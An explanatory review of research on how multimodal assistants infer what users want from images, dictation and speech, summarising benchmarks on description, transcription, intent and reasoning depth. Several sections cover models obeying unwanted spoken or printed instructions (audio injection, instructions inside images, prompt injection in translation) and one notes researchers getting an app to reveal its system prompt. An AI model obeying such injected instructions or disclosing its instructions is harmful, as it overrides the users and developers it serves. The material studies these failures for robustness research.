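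LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP have no score for the printed question alone because they tended to describe the picture, including its text, instead of answering. The typed instruction in the last row was meant to prevent this mode error. With it, both models tried to answer but said "yes" to 99% of the questions, so they attempted the right task and did it badly. The third row also suggests that the mode error wasn't the only problem, since LLaVA-1.5 lost 20 points when the question appeared in the picture even though it was also typed.

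Wang and colleagues trace this to CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, which is closely related to the one in InstructBLIP. In 35 pictures, the encoder's last layer gave far more attention to the strip of text than to the rest of the image. This fits their explanation, but they did not test it by reducing that attention. They also believe all three models can read the printed questions accurately, which is hard to reconcile with the misreadings that Li and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5.

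### Newer models and printed questions

Most of the models discussed so far are old, but *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with newer ones, including GPT-5.2. The researchers turned test questions into images of black text on white and gave the models only those images. The tests include MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics word problems.

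| Model | MMLU, typed | MMLU, image only | GSM8K, typed | GSM8K, image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.0% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.3% | 73.8% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.4% | 71.0% | 93.6% | 30.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.8% | 33.9% | 78.0% | 42.5% |

A description of the page would be marked wrong as an answer to a mathematics problem, so these scores mean that GPT-5.2 made that mode error on at most 3.5% of the GSM8K images. By late 2025, the best models had largely stopped describing images that contained only a clearly printed exercise, and answered the exercise instead. They also did fairly well on screenshots of Wikipedia pages with a question at the top, where GPT-5.2 scored 94% and Qwen3-VL-8B 84.5%.

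Qwen3-VL-8B's collapse on GSM8K has a different cause. Its responses averaged 617 characters for typed problems and 32 for images. Thirty-two characters is too short for a description, so the model was presumably answering without working through the problem. It could read the text, since it scored 94.8% when it first transcribed the image and then received its own transcript as a typed question. Sun and colleagues trained it on images paired with the worked solutions it had written for the typed versions, and its image-only score rose to 92.7%. As with *VoQA*, a modest amount of training on the missing kind of example restored most of the lost performance.

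Typed text doesn't always help. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on GSM8K with the image alone, but 4.5% when it received the problem as an image and the general instruction as text.

Photographs of real homework are much messier than black text on white. For *MathReal*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected 2,000 pictures from 1.5 million that users had uploaded of exercises, many blurred, rotated or in shadow. The best of 40 multimodal models, Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro, scored 53.9% on a subset of 480. The models received a typed instruction to reason, so the score reflects how well they read and solved the exercises rather than how they chose a task.

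That choice can be hard even when the question is in the picture, because some of the photographs contain handwritten answers or working. Feng and colleagues classify the handwriting as interference and count only the solution to the printed exercise as correct. But a pupil who photographs a finished exercise may want the assistant to check the handwritten work.

A student who is stuck halfway through a problem might want only a hint. In *MMTutorBench*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models images of unfinished handwritten mathematics and told them to act as a tutor who explains only the next step. Adding a typed question in the student's voice raised every model's score, by 0.42 points out of 6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 1.01 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They suggest that the model doesn't have to infer what has confused the student when it is given the question.

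The models also had trouble staying in the role of tutor. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to the current step in 69% of its responses and GPT-5 in 36%, although the instructions forbade a full solution. Solving a problem for someone who wanted tutoring is close to a mode error. These results also suggest that models no longer default to description for every kind of picture, and that they are more likely to finish an unfinished calculation than to describe it.

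### How little a picture says about what its owner needs

Without a printed question, the model has only the subject of the picture and what it has learned about why people photograph such things. A benchmark for online shopping gives an idea of how much the model can infer from the subject. *MIPR* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,522 searches from the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, each with a picture and a question. In one, the picture shows a rusty kitchen knife and the shopper asks how to make it look like new. Good results include a food-safe rust remover and a rust eraser. An industrial rust remover is wrong because it isn't safe for food, and a new knife is wrong because it doesn't fix the old one.

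The test used search models that rank 30,731 products by how well they match the query. The measure, nDCG@10, rewards a model for placing good products near the top of its first ten results:

DCG@10 = Σ gain(i) / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to 10

An ideal product has a gain of 2, a usable but weaker one 1, and any other 0. Dividing a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives a score from 0 to 100%. If only one product in the catalogue suits the query, the score is 100% when that product is ranked first, 50% when it is third, and 0 when it is eleventh.

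| Query | nDCG@10, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 6.2% |
| Question only | 24.7% |
| Both | 38.8% |

The question alone was four times as useful as the picture alone. A search model that sees only the knife will probably look for similar things, such as other knives, much as a vision-language model describes what an image shows. Both respond to the subject of the picture, but the shopper's need concerns something outside it.

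The figures exaggerate the gap for pictures in general, because the researchers kept only searches in which both parts of the query mattered and the shopper hadn't named a product. Someone who photographs a lamp to find the same one would be much easier to serve. The test also measures product search, whereas an assistant could infer from the rust that the user probably wants to remove it. Even when the best model had both parts of the query, spelling out the shopper's intent in words raised its score from 49.2% to 59.2%.

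People who search this way may want something other than the same lamp. *MMIntentFlow* (2026), which covers search with pictures and text on the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, distinguishes people who want the object in a picture from those who want a variant of it and those who want the picture itself, for instance in higher resolution. It also has an unclear-intent category for queries whose picture and text together give the system nothing to act on.

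Even the person who took a picture may forget why. For *Intent Lenses*, the system that turns conference photos into notes, the researchers interviewed four doctoral students about slides they had photographed. The students had wanted summaries, references to related work, ideas for future research or examples of good design. The photos didn't record these purposes, so it was hard to tell later why someone had taken a particular one. The sample is small, but the point doesn't depend on its size, because the same slide could serve all four purposes.

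### A remark that isn't a request

People often send a picture with a remark that hints at what they want. A remark is an indirect speech act when its literal meaning differs from its purpose, as when someone says "It's cold in here" to get a window closed. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, tested whether models can use a picture to interpret such remarks. Their benchmark, READI, has 57 items in Korean and 45 in English. Each item pairs a generated picture of a social situation with one person's words, and the model picks the speaker's purpose from four options.

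The items have three levels of indirectness, illustrated in order by "Can you open the window?", "I wish we had some fresh air" and "The air feels stuffy". Average accuracy across these levels was 80%, 85% and 45% in English, and 77%, 58% and 50% in Korean. Guessing would score 25%.

The researchers also shuffled the pictures, so that each utterance came with an unrelated scene.

| Model | English | English, shuffled | Korean | Korean, shuffled |
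|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 93% | 80% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 73% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 76% | 69% | 52% | 50% |
| InternVL 3.5 (8B) | 76% | 64% | 49% | 42% |
| LLaVA (7B) | 51% | 47% | 25% | 27% |

Kim and colleagues take the drops as evidence that the task requires the picture, but the drops are modest. With the wrong pictures, Gemini 3 lost 13 percentage points in English, or about six of the 45 items, and still got 80% right. Most of the answers must be guessable from the words and the four options, which fits the finding in *MIPR* that text carries more information about intent than a picture does.

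READI tests how well a model understands what one person wants from another. The models' mistakes resemble the tendency to describe an image that comes without a question. In one common type, the model took the person's words as a plain statement and chose an option that described the situation, overlooking cues such as a cluttered room or a troubled face. READI lists the possible purposes, but an assistant that receives a photograph and the words "it's spreading" has to think of them itself.

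### How often a description is enough

If the assistant can't tell what the sender wants, a description has one advantage over a guess, since it may answer several possible questions. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual Questions* (Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles, 2025) tested this with 92 pictures that blind and low-vision people had taken to ask about something, such as what kind of drink was in a can. Gemini 2.5 Pro described each picture without seeing the question, and the description answered it in 58 cases, or 63%.

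In a second version, the system looked up the four most similar pictures in a collection of 491 and gave Gemini the questions that people had asked about them. These questions suggest what people are likely to want to know about this kind of picture. The description then answered the hidden question in 70 cases, or 76%. The researchers rated the descriptions themselves, preferring these in 54% of cases and the plain ones in 21%.

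A description is therefore often a sensible response to a photograph sent without a question. To do better by answering one specific question, an assistant would have to guess the right question in more than 63% of these cases. However, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that apps for blind users tend to give long descriptions of everything, so users have to get through irrelevant details to reach the one that matters.

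The prompt instructed Gemini to describe the pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have done so without being told. The researchers had adapted the prompt from Be My AI, an app that describes pictures for blind people, after getting the app to reveal its instructions. The last instruction requires the model to describe the first picture. Description is the default in that product because the developer wrote it into the system prompt.

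## How do models tell a command from material to work on?

A system prompt can make description the default task in an app for blind people, but system prompts don't always keep an assistant to one task. The most common complaint comes from people who dictate a question and get an answer instead of a transcript.

In *Gemini 2.5 Flash Transcriptions*, a post on Google's forum, the developer Quinn_Damerell described a typical case. Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed speech well about 95% of the time but tried to reply to it the other 5%. A user who said "What model are you?" usually got "I'm Google Gemini." This happened even though the system prompt forbade the model to chat, answer or follow instructions in the audio, and included that question among its five examples of correct output.

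The 5% is a share of all recordings, so the rate for questions was probably much higher. If a tenth of the recordings were questions, as in the dictation app imagined earlier, and the errors occurred only on questions, the model answered half of them.

A respondent on the forum tried to reproduce the problem and couldn't. This is weak evidence that the problem isn't real, because the developer hadn't yet posted the system prompt. Also, if 5% of recordings fail, a batch of 20 will have no failures 36% of the time.

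Users of dictation apps report the same error. In *Ability to have language model ignore questions*, a post on Superwhisper's feedback page, someone who dictates searches into Google complains of getting answers instead of search terms, despite adding the instruction "do not answer questions". Such posts show that the error happens, but not how common it is, because people without the problem have no reason to write one.

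### A model that failed to transcribe questions

*Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (Allauzen, Bagby and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether models can tell a command from material to work on. The researchers, at Google, had several models transcribe spoken questions in 17 languages. They found no prompt that made OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio do so reliably. It kept adding comments, answering the questions or refusing, so they recorded "fail" instead of a word error rate.

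The model didn't reliably write down what people said, even though it could evidently make out much of it. In another task, it ranked similar-sounding transcripts by how well they matched a recording, and it scored 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order gets 0.02 to 0.03.

Allauzen and colleagues don't report how many questions the model answered, and the rate can't be worked out from the other models' WERs. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 35.5%, close to Whisper's 32.9%, so it must have transcribed most of the questions. Both models' WERs exceeded 100% in some languages. Long replies would have that effect, but Whisper has no conversational mode, so a WER that high doesn't show that Gemini replied to the questions.

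The most accurate model was GPT-4o-transcribe, a speech recogniser that OpenAI built on GPT-4o, with a WER of 24.9%. Specialised models can still make the opposite mistake and treat a command as content. In a user report, *Transcription model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe prompt leakage*, the smaller version often responds to breathing or background noise by writing out the last sentence of its prompt, as if someone had said it.

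### Why a model that only tidies text can answer

Many dictation apps use two models. A speech recogniser writes the transcript, then a language model removes filler words and corrects the punctuation. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) calls this the conventional design and presents a single model that does both jobs. In the two-model design, the language model receives only the transcript, but it can still make the same error.

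A language model that rewrites dictated text can mistake a question in that text for one it should answer. In Paraspeech's *When rewriting, transcribed dictation, thinks I'm asking it a question*, a user of the dictation app dictated a question asking the coding assistant Claude Code which model it was. The words "I am Claude" appeared before the user had sent anything. With rewriting turned off, the app typed the question as spoken, so the speech recogniser had presumably worked correctly and the rewriting model had answered the question. The app's developer blamed the language model and its prompt. *Transcribe, Don't Answer*, a post about another app, describes the same fault in a model that should only have rephrased the text.

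A dictation app's instruction to tidy a transcript and the transcript itself reach the language model as one sequence, separated at most by markers that show whose turn it is. In a chat, a question in the user's turn almost always calls for an answer, and instruction tuning has repeatedly trained the model to give one. If the app puts the transcript in the user's turn, its instruction has to override that training whenever the user dictates a question. The problem doesn't appear with dictated statements, because they contain nothing to answer.

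Text models also make this error. *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (2024) tested them on translating factual questions, sometimes with an added line telling them to answer instead. In some model families, larger models did worse when the prompt contained no worked examples. The measure was crude, since it only checked for a question mark in the output, but the result suggests that more capable models aren't always better at translating a question instead of answering it.

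*ASIDE* (2025) uses a more careful measure, developed by Zverev and colleagues. It starts with 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a text to work on, and adds an unrelated instruction to one or the other. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction when it is in the command but not when it is in the text. Without the first condition, a model that ignored every extra instruction would get a perfect score. The same method would suit models that tidy dictation, with dictated questions as the extra instructions.

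Some complaints have simpler causes. *It answers me instead of typing what I said*, a help page for a third dictation app, OpenWhispr, lists two. The user may have pressed the shortcut for the app's voice agent or started a sentence with the agent's name. In either case, the app's routing selected conversational mode. The page recommends checking the raw transcript. If it contains the user's words but the final text is an answer, the error happened after transcription.

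### Commands in the middle of dictation

A dictation system can't treat everything it hears as text to type. Someone who says "Let's meet on Tuesday, no, Wednesday" wants the second day to replace the first. Older products such as Dragon avoid this problem by reserving fixed command phrases, which users have to memorise.

In *Toward Interactive Dictation*, Li, Eisner and colleagues (2023) tried to recognize spoken commands without requiring fixed phrases. Eleven people dictated emails and edited them aloud in their own words, holding down a key whenever they gave a command. The key presses showed which words were commands, and the researchers trained a small language model to identify those words from the transcript alone.

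The model divided and labelled 85.3% of transcripts without mistakes. It tended to make errors when the speech recogniser had put sentence breaks in the wrong places, or when people phrased commands like dictation. In one example from the paper, the speaker dictates a sentence about an event "on the 23rd" and then corrects it by saying "on Friday the 23rd", but the grammar of that phrase doesn't show that it is a correction.

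Li and colleagues note that people dictating to another person often mark switches between dictation and commands by pitch, loudness and timing. Their model received only text, so it couldn't use these clues. The tidying model in a two-stage app has the same limitation, but a model that receives the audio could in principle use them.

This study directly measures how well the model separates commands from content, but commands were common in its data. They made up 3,225 of the 4,184 segments, partly because one task consisted of repeating edits. Ordinary dictation contains far fewer commands, so if the model missed commands and mistook dictation for commands at the same rates there, a larger share of the commands it detected would be false alarms.

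### When speech and text disagree about a fact

The dictation complaints suggest that speech can override written instructions, but a test in which speech and text conflict seems to show the opposite. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) introduced ALME, a set of 57,602 test items in eight languages. Each item pairs a recording of natural speech with a transcript that is wrong in one detail, such as a number, an adjective, a time or a "not".

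For example, the speaker might mention three cats where the transcript has five. The model has to choose between "three" and "five". The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and instructs the model to answer from what it hears. The result is the Text Dominance Ratio:

TDR = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow the audio)

A model that always follows the speech scores 0%, and one that guesses scores about 50%.

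| Model | TDR, all languages | TDR, English | TDR, Chinese | Accuracy with audio alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6% | 8.1% | 31.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 23.2% | 11.3% | 42.8% | 92.7% |
| Ultravox | 48.8% | 39.2% | 57.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2% | 69.2% | 56.2% | 77.9% |

Mishearing explains only a small part of Gemini's ratio, because Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly with audio alone. Its accuracy was nearly as high in Chinese (96.2%) as in English (97.7%), but it followed the wrong transcript four times as often in Chinese.

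For comparison, Billa replaced the recording with Whisper's transcript, so that the conflict was between two texts, and kept only the items in which Whisper had transcribed the disputed detail correctly. The ratio fell to 1.6% for Gemini and 0.9% for GPT-4o. Both models could follow an instruction about which source to trust, but they did so much less reliably when that source was audio.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. In a test of Gemini on English and Japanese, describing the transcript as deliberately corrupted reduced the ratio from 19.0% to 3.8%, while requiring the model to transcribe the recording before answering raised it to 33.0%. Transcribing first did not cause this problem for SOLLA, the model that writes out spoken questions before answering them, but SOLLA received no competing text.

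The order of the inputs may have inflated these ratios. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) re-examined MCR-BENCH, an earlier test of conflicts between audio and text in which the audio always came first. Moving the audio after the text raised accuracy by 17.0, 15.1 and 51.3 percentage points in three comparisons. The audio also comes first in ALME's prompts, so some of the apparent preference for text may be a preference for whatever comes later.

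### Tuning the adapter and the language model

Billa also tuned Ultravox in two ways, changing only the adapter in one version and only the language model in the other. The second version used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the original parameters. In both versions, half the training examples had a conflicting transcript and half a correct one, and the right answer always agreed with the speech. Billa tested both versions on kinds of conflict left out of training.

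| Version of Ultravox | TDR | Accuracy with audio alone | Accuracy with audio and a correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 49.4% | 80.1% | 85.3% |
| Adapter tuned | 75.9% | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| Language model tuned | 25.5% | 56.3% | 86.2% |

Tuning the adapter made the model follow the text more, although the training rewarded following the speech. Tuning the language model had the intended effect. Billa concludes that the choice between speech and text depends more on the language model than on how the audio reaches it.

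Another possible explanation is that the version with the tuned adapter follows the text because it can no longer make much use of the sound. With audio alone, both tuned versions scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

The other version could barely answer from speech alone, yet when the speech and transcript conflicted, it chose the answer that matched the speech about three quarters of the time. It may have learned to pick the option that contradicts the transcript whenever the prompt warns of errors. ALME's prompts include that warning only when the transcript is wrong, so this shortcut would give the right answer without using the audio. It could also explain part of the improvement when the prompt describes the transcript as deliberately corrupted. Adding a third option that matches neither the speech nor the transcript would help detect the shortcut.

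Other evidence points to the language model. In *One Waveform, Two Stories* (2026), Cho and colleagues found that text can suppress audio information in a model's late layers even when that information is intact. This fits Gemini's results on ALME, where it could recognize the disputed word but didn't always use it.

### Which facts to believe and which task to do

ALME only partly contradicts the dictation cases, because Gemini and GPT-4o followed the speech in most trials and only Qwen2-Audio clearly favoured the text.

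The written instruction also treats speech differently in the two situations. In ALME, it says to follow the speech, so a model that follows the transcript disobeys it. A dictation app's instruction forbids a reply, so the model disobeys by answering what it hears. In both cases, the model fails to disregard something the instruction says to disregard.

The model should disregard a claim in ALME, but a request in dictation. ALME's typed question states the task, so only the facts are in dispute. When someone dictates "What model are you?", the model may recognize every word correctly and still have to decide whether to answer. The two findings are compatible because a model could give text more weight than speech as evidence and still treat speech as the user's request.

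To test this explanation, researchers would have to put the same models through both kinds of conflict. Two studies come close. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues (2025) tested five models on recordings containing instructions the user had not given. The user typed a question about a recorded passage, but the recording also contained a different, spoken question, and the researchers counted how often each model resisted it. The other study, ALME, includes two of the same models.

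| Model | Resisted the unwanted spoken question | Followed the speech in ALME |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 94% | – |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 92% | – |
| SALMONN | 48% | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 3% | 77% |

Qwen2-Audio's results fit the explanation well. When text and speech conflicted about facts, it usually followed the text, but when they conflicted about the task, it followed the speech in 90% of cases. GPT-4o-audio mostly followed the speech in both tests. But Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen-omni-turbo nearly always followed the typed question, so speech does not generally override text in conflicts over the task.

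The comparison is loose because the recordings and prompts differ, and only ALME's prompts included an instruction to trust the audio. The conflict Hou and colleagues studied is also narrower than a choice of mode, because the model answers a question whichever input it follows.

*Hearing is Believing* found that a user's misleading remarks have more effect when spoken, and that the effect was strongest when the question was spoken too. The researchers suggest that models retain evidence from audio less reliably and that a spoken remark is a stronger conversational signal. If so, whether a model takes speech to be the user talking to it may matter more than whether the conflict concerns a fact or a task. ALME's recordings, by contrast, are isolated sentences that a model could easily treat as material to work on.

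None of these studies separates the two explanations. That would take an experiment that varied whether the conflict concerned a fact or a task, and whether the speech came from the user, while keeping the model, the voice and the order of the inputs constant.

### Instructions the user did not give

In tests by Hou and colleagues, models differed by up to 91 percentage points in how often they resisted unwanted spoken questions. Models that scored higher on a standard test of following typed instructions tended to resist less often. This is plausible, because a model that has learned to carry out any instruction it recognises will also carry out unwanted ones.

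Five models are too few to establish such a relationship. With five data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The models also differ in developer, size and training, any of which could produce the same pattern. The finding that models with better safety scores resisted more has the same weakness.

A high score for resistance doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that can't make out the spoken question will also ignore it. This may have helped SALMONN, which resisted 48% of the time. In Sun and colleagues' tests, SALMONN did badly when the instruction and the material were in the same recording. A system prompt telling the models to put the user's own question first raised SALMONN's resistance score to 75%, but GPT-4o-audio's only from 3% to 5%.

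### Instructions inside images

Vision models favor typed instructions over instructions printed in an image. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gave six recent models two harmless instructions that they couldn't both follow, one typed and one in an image. When either instruction came alone, the models followed it almost every time, so they could read and act on printed text. When the two conflicted, Claude Haiku 4.5 was twice as likely to follow the typed instruction as the printed one, and Kimi-K2.6 was 300 times as likely. The researchers varied which input came first, so order alone can't explain the preference. The figure of 300 must rest on very few responses that followed the image, but all six models favored the typed instruction.

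These conflicts concern the task, and models follow the typed text, so the difference between facts and tasks can't by itself explain when a model follows text. Training may account for the contrast with speech. Models trained for voice chat learn that speech can be the user's request, but the training data for vision models may contain few requests inside images, the gap that Jiang and colleagues pointed out. Vision models could therefore learn to treat printed words as part of the picture whenever they have typed instructions to follow.

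That habit is useful when someone photographs a poster, whose words come from somebody else. It is less useful when the user's own request is in the image and the only typed text is a developer's system prompt. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) trains models for the second case. Each of its 7,192 training examples pairs a system instruction with a user request, and the two conflict in half of the examples. In one version of the set, half the requests are typed and half appear as black text in an image. Putting a request in an image changes nothing else about the example, and the correct response still depends on who gave each instruction.

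In this data set, the printed words always come from the user. With an ordinary photograph of, say, homework or a poster, the model first has to work out whether the user wants it to act on the words.

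## When should an assistant reply at once, reason at length or ask?

Once an assistant has recognised a request, it still has to decide how much work to put into it. When a pupil photographs a geometry exercise and asks for help, the assistant can answer at once, reason for half a minute first, or ask whether the pupil wants a solution or a hint. The depth of reasoning is part of the mode, although people rarely state it. Guessing quickly can fail someone who needs a careful solution, but reasoning at length can annoy someone who only wants a simple fact, such as the capital of France.

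Most research on reasoning depth measures accuracy and delay on tasks that the researchers stated in full. It shows what an assistant gains by reasoning longer, but seldom shows whether the assistant chose the depth its user wanted.

### What a voice assistant loses by replying at once

A pause that hardly matters on a screen is awkward in speech, so developers build voice systems to start talking quickly. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, measured how well such systems reason. They took 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks, reworded them for speech and had a synthetic voice read them. The resulting benchmark, VERA, covers competition mathematics, web research, graduate-level science, long documents and factual recall. These are the results for some of the systems:

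| System | Mathematics | Science | Facts | Average of all five parts | Time to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime (voice) | 6.1% | 13.0% | 27.4% | 11.3% | 2.7 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (voice) | 3.5% | 11.2% | 17.0% | 10.3% | 0.9 s |
| LiveAnswer (voice, with GPT-5 reasoning) | 59.1% | 31.7% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 10.5 s |
| GPT-4o (text) | 10.4% | 21.7% | 37.5% | 16.5% | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (text) | 37.4% | 38.5% | 31.6% | 39.6% | 26.7 s |
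| GPT-5, low effort (text) | 74.8% | 42.2% | 48.3% | 51.7% | 4.5 s |
| GPT-5, high effort (text) | 63.5% | 50.3% | 49.5% | 54.0% | 35.9 s |

Lin and colleagues emphasise the contrast between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime, both from OpenAI. They attribute it to the way voice systems produce speech. A text model can draft, check and revise an answer before giving it, but a voice system can't revise what it has already said.

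GPT-4o's results suggest that speech accounts for little of this gap. GPT-4o, an older model that answers without reasoning first, received the questions as text. On average, it still scored only five points more than GPT-realtime and 35 points less than GPT-5 at low effort. On mathematics, it solved 12 of the 115 problems and GPT-realtime solved seven. GPT-4o could also search the web, and GPT-realtime apparently could not, so even this small difference may not be due to speech. Much of GPT-5's lead probably comes from being a stronger model that reasons before it answers.

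Giving GPT-realtime the same questions as text would test the effect of speech more directly. The researchers chose not to use voice models with text input as the baseline, because such models are still built for speed. They describe the study as a survey of existing systems, which cannot isolate the effect of speech.

They tested three possible causes of the gap, including a lack of time to think. The thinking mode of Audio Flamingo 3, an open model, raised its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but its average accuracy fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. Since the model solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode, this result is weak evidence of what extra time would do for a stronger model.

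Unclear speech is unlikely to explain the systems' poor reasoning. The word error rate of their spoken answers ranged from 7.9% to 19.8%, and systems at both ends of the range reasoned badly. However, almost all the scores were too low to reveal a smaller effect.

For the third test, the researchers built LiveAnswer, which separates reasoning from speaking. It transcribes the question, GPT-5 works on it, and a faster model, Llama 3.3, turns the reasoning into speech as it arrives. LiveAnswer's average was low mainly because it scored 0.2% on the long documents, where the answer must match the source exactly and the narrating model changed the wording. On the other four parts, it averaged 33.7%, compared with 11.8% for GPT-realtime and 44.4% for GPT-5 at low effort. Adding a reasoning model closed about two thirds of the gap between those two systems. Users waited more than ten seconds for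 the first sound, but nearly all of that was transcription, which developers can speed up.

The benefit depended heavily on the question. LiveAnswer beat GPT-realtime by 53 points on mathematics but by less than four on factual questions. More reasoning isn't always better in text either. GPT-5 solved 13 fewer mathematics problems at high effort than at low. An assistant that reasons to the same depth on every request will be too shallow for some or needlessly slow for others.

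### Thinking while the user is still talking

A voice assistant can hide some of its reasoning time by starting before the user has finished. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni to do this. Every half second, the model chooses an action:

- Wait: listen to more of the recording.
- Think: write a short note about what it has heard, which it can reread later.
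- Answer: give the final response.

While the user is speaking, the model can only wait or think. Once the speech ends, it must write one last note and then answer. It therefore learns when to think, but not when to answer or whether a question needs more thought than usual.

Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate about 74,000 examples with notes and answers by GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning then scored each complete sequence of actions:

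reward = A + F + S + 3U + T + 0.45 · A · C

- A is whether the answer is correct.
- F is whether the actions follow the required format.
- S is how short the last note is.
- U is whether the notes come soon after the speaker says something that affects the answer.
- T is the quality of the notes.
- C is whether the notes support the answer. It counts only when A is above zero.

If the model breaks the format, for example by answering before the user has finished, it receives only the format score, so a correct answer can't make up for interrupting. Timing counts three times as much as correctness, because a model rewarded only for correct answers could wait until the end and do all its reasoning then.

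The researchers tested the model on 8,959 synthetic spoken questions.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Omni | Accuracy | Length of last note |
|---|---|---|
| Original, hearing the whole question at once | 70.8% | 10.27 tokens |
| Original, choosing an action every half second | 67.6% | 10.44 tokens |
| After imitation | 66.1% | 9.82 tokens |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.3% | 8.99 tokens |

The trained model was 2.7 points more accurate than the original model working in half-second steps, and its last note was 14% shorter. But when the original model listened to the end instead, it was slightly more accurate than the trained model, and its last note was only 1.3 tokens longer. The training mostly recovered the accuracy lost by working in steps.

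Song and colleagues use the length of the last note as a stand-in for delay. They don't compare the versions in seconds, and users probably wouldn't notice a saving of one or two tokens. The method might save more on problems that need long reasoning, but these notes were very short.

On 186 questions recorded by five people, the original model scored 64.0%, the imitation version 68.8% and the final version 65.1%. The final version got only two more recordings right than the original. It was also the only trained version with a shorter last note than the original, so on real speech no version was clearly best on both score and note length.

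### Choosing whether to reason at all

Other models decide whether a question needs reasoning at all. Song and colleagues describe Audio-Thinker, an audio model that processes the whole recording, then chooses whether to write out its reasoning before answering. They also cite earlier work in which written reasoning helped audio models with easy and medium tasks but sometimes hurt their performance on hard ones, when the reasoning was poor or too long. A model that reasons whenever a question looks hard could therefore do worse on those questions than if it answered at once.

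*Think or Not?* (2025) applies the idea to vision-language models. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on examples of reasoning, but randomly replaced some of the reasoning with an empty passage so that the model learned it could skip reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the model then tried answering with and without reasoning, and training favoured whichever scored better. Its responses became up to 90% shorter than those of a model trained to reason every time, without losing accuracy.

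In both cases, training teaches the model which questions it can answer correctly without reasoning, but not how long a user is willing to wait. A pupil checking one answer and a teacher preparing a worked solution might send the same photograph, and a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on which of them sent it.

### Routers that choose for the user

A router, rather than the model that answers, decides how much reasoning a request gets. ChatGPT made this familiar in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a fast model and a reasoning model, with a router to choose between them. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" because the "autoswitcher" had been down for part of the previous day. He also said that OpenAI was adjusting when the router switched. Within a week, users could choose between the fast and reasoning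 settings themselves.

The fault shows that a routing error is hard to recognise from outside the system. Users who saw weak answers could reasonably conclude that the new model was weak, although the reasoning model that could have done better was still available.

Routers for voice assistants also need to be fast, because the user waits while they decide. *Batched Speech Decisions Without Decoding* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an in-car assistant that calls a language model up to three times per turn just for small decisions, such as whether it needs a tool. These calls account for 30% of the text its language models read.

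Their system, DuplexJev, avoids writing out an answer to each of these questions. It presents the choices as lettered options and reads the probability that the language model gives to each letter as its next token:

P(option k) = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_k is the model's raw score for the letter of option k, and the sum is over all the options. The calculation leaves out every other token, so the result is always one of the permitted options and has a probability.

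Ten such decisions took 92 milliseconds, compared with 1.57 seconds when the same language model wrote them out. The decisions included where to route the request, how urgent it was and whether the user had finished speaking. The researchers measured these times using transcripts instead of audio, which they consider a close approximation.

The router was tested for speed but not for how often it chose the right route. The nearest evidence is a test in which the system sorted turns into four kinds, including finished, unfinished and "wait". It got 76% to 77% right from sound, and the language model got 80.5% right from transcripts. Both missed about 70% of the turns whose correct label was "wait". A router with that weakness would often respond when it should wait.

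Reading the answer off a single token also leaves the model no room to reason. In a separate test of general questions, the errors the language model made when given transcripts were on arithmetic and dates, which it might have got right by working step by step. A router that decides in one step may have the same trouble with requests that only look simple.

### Company or analysis

People also differ in the tone they want. Someone who says "I had another argument with my sister" may want sympathy, advice or an assessment of who was right. An assistant could make a mode error either by choosing analytic mode and responding with a numbered plan, or by choosing conversational mode and saying "That sounds exhausting."

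People who speak to an assistant may be more likely to want company than people who type, and usage data from OpenAI appear to support this. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to detect one emotional cue in a conversation. Some cues come from the user, such as seeking support, and others from the assistant, such as using a pet name. The researchers ran the classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most classifiers detected their cue three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

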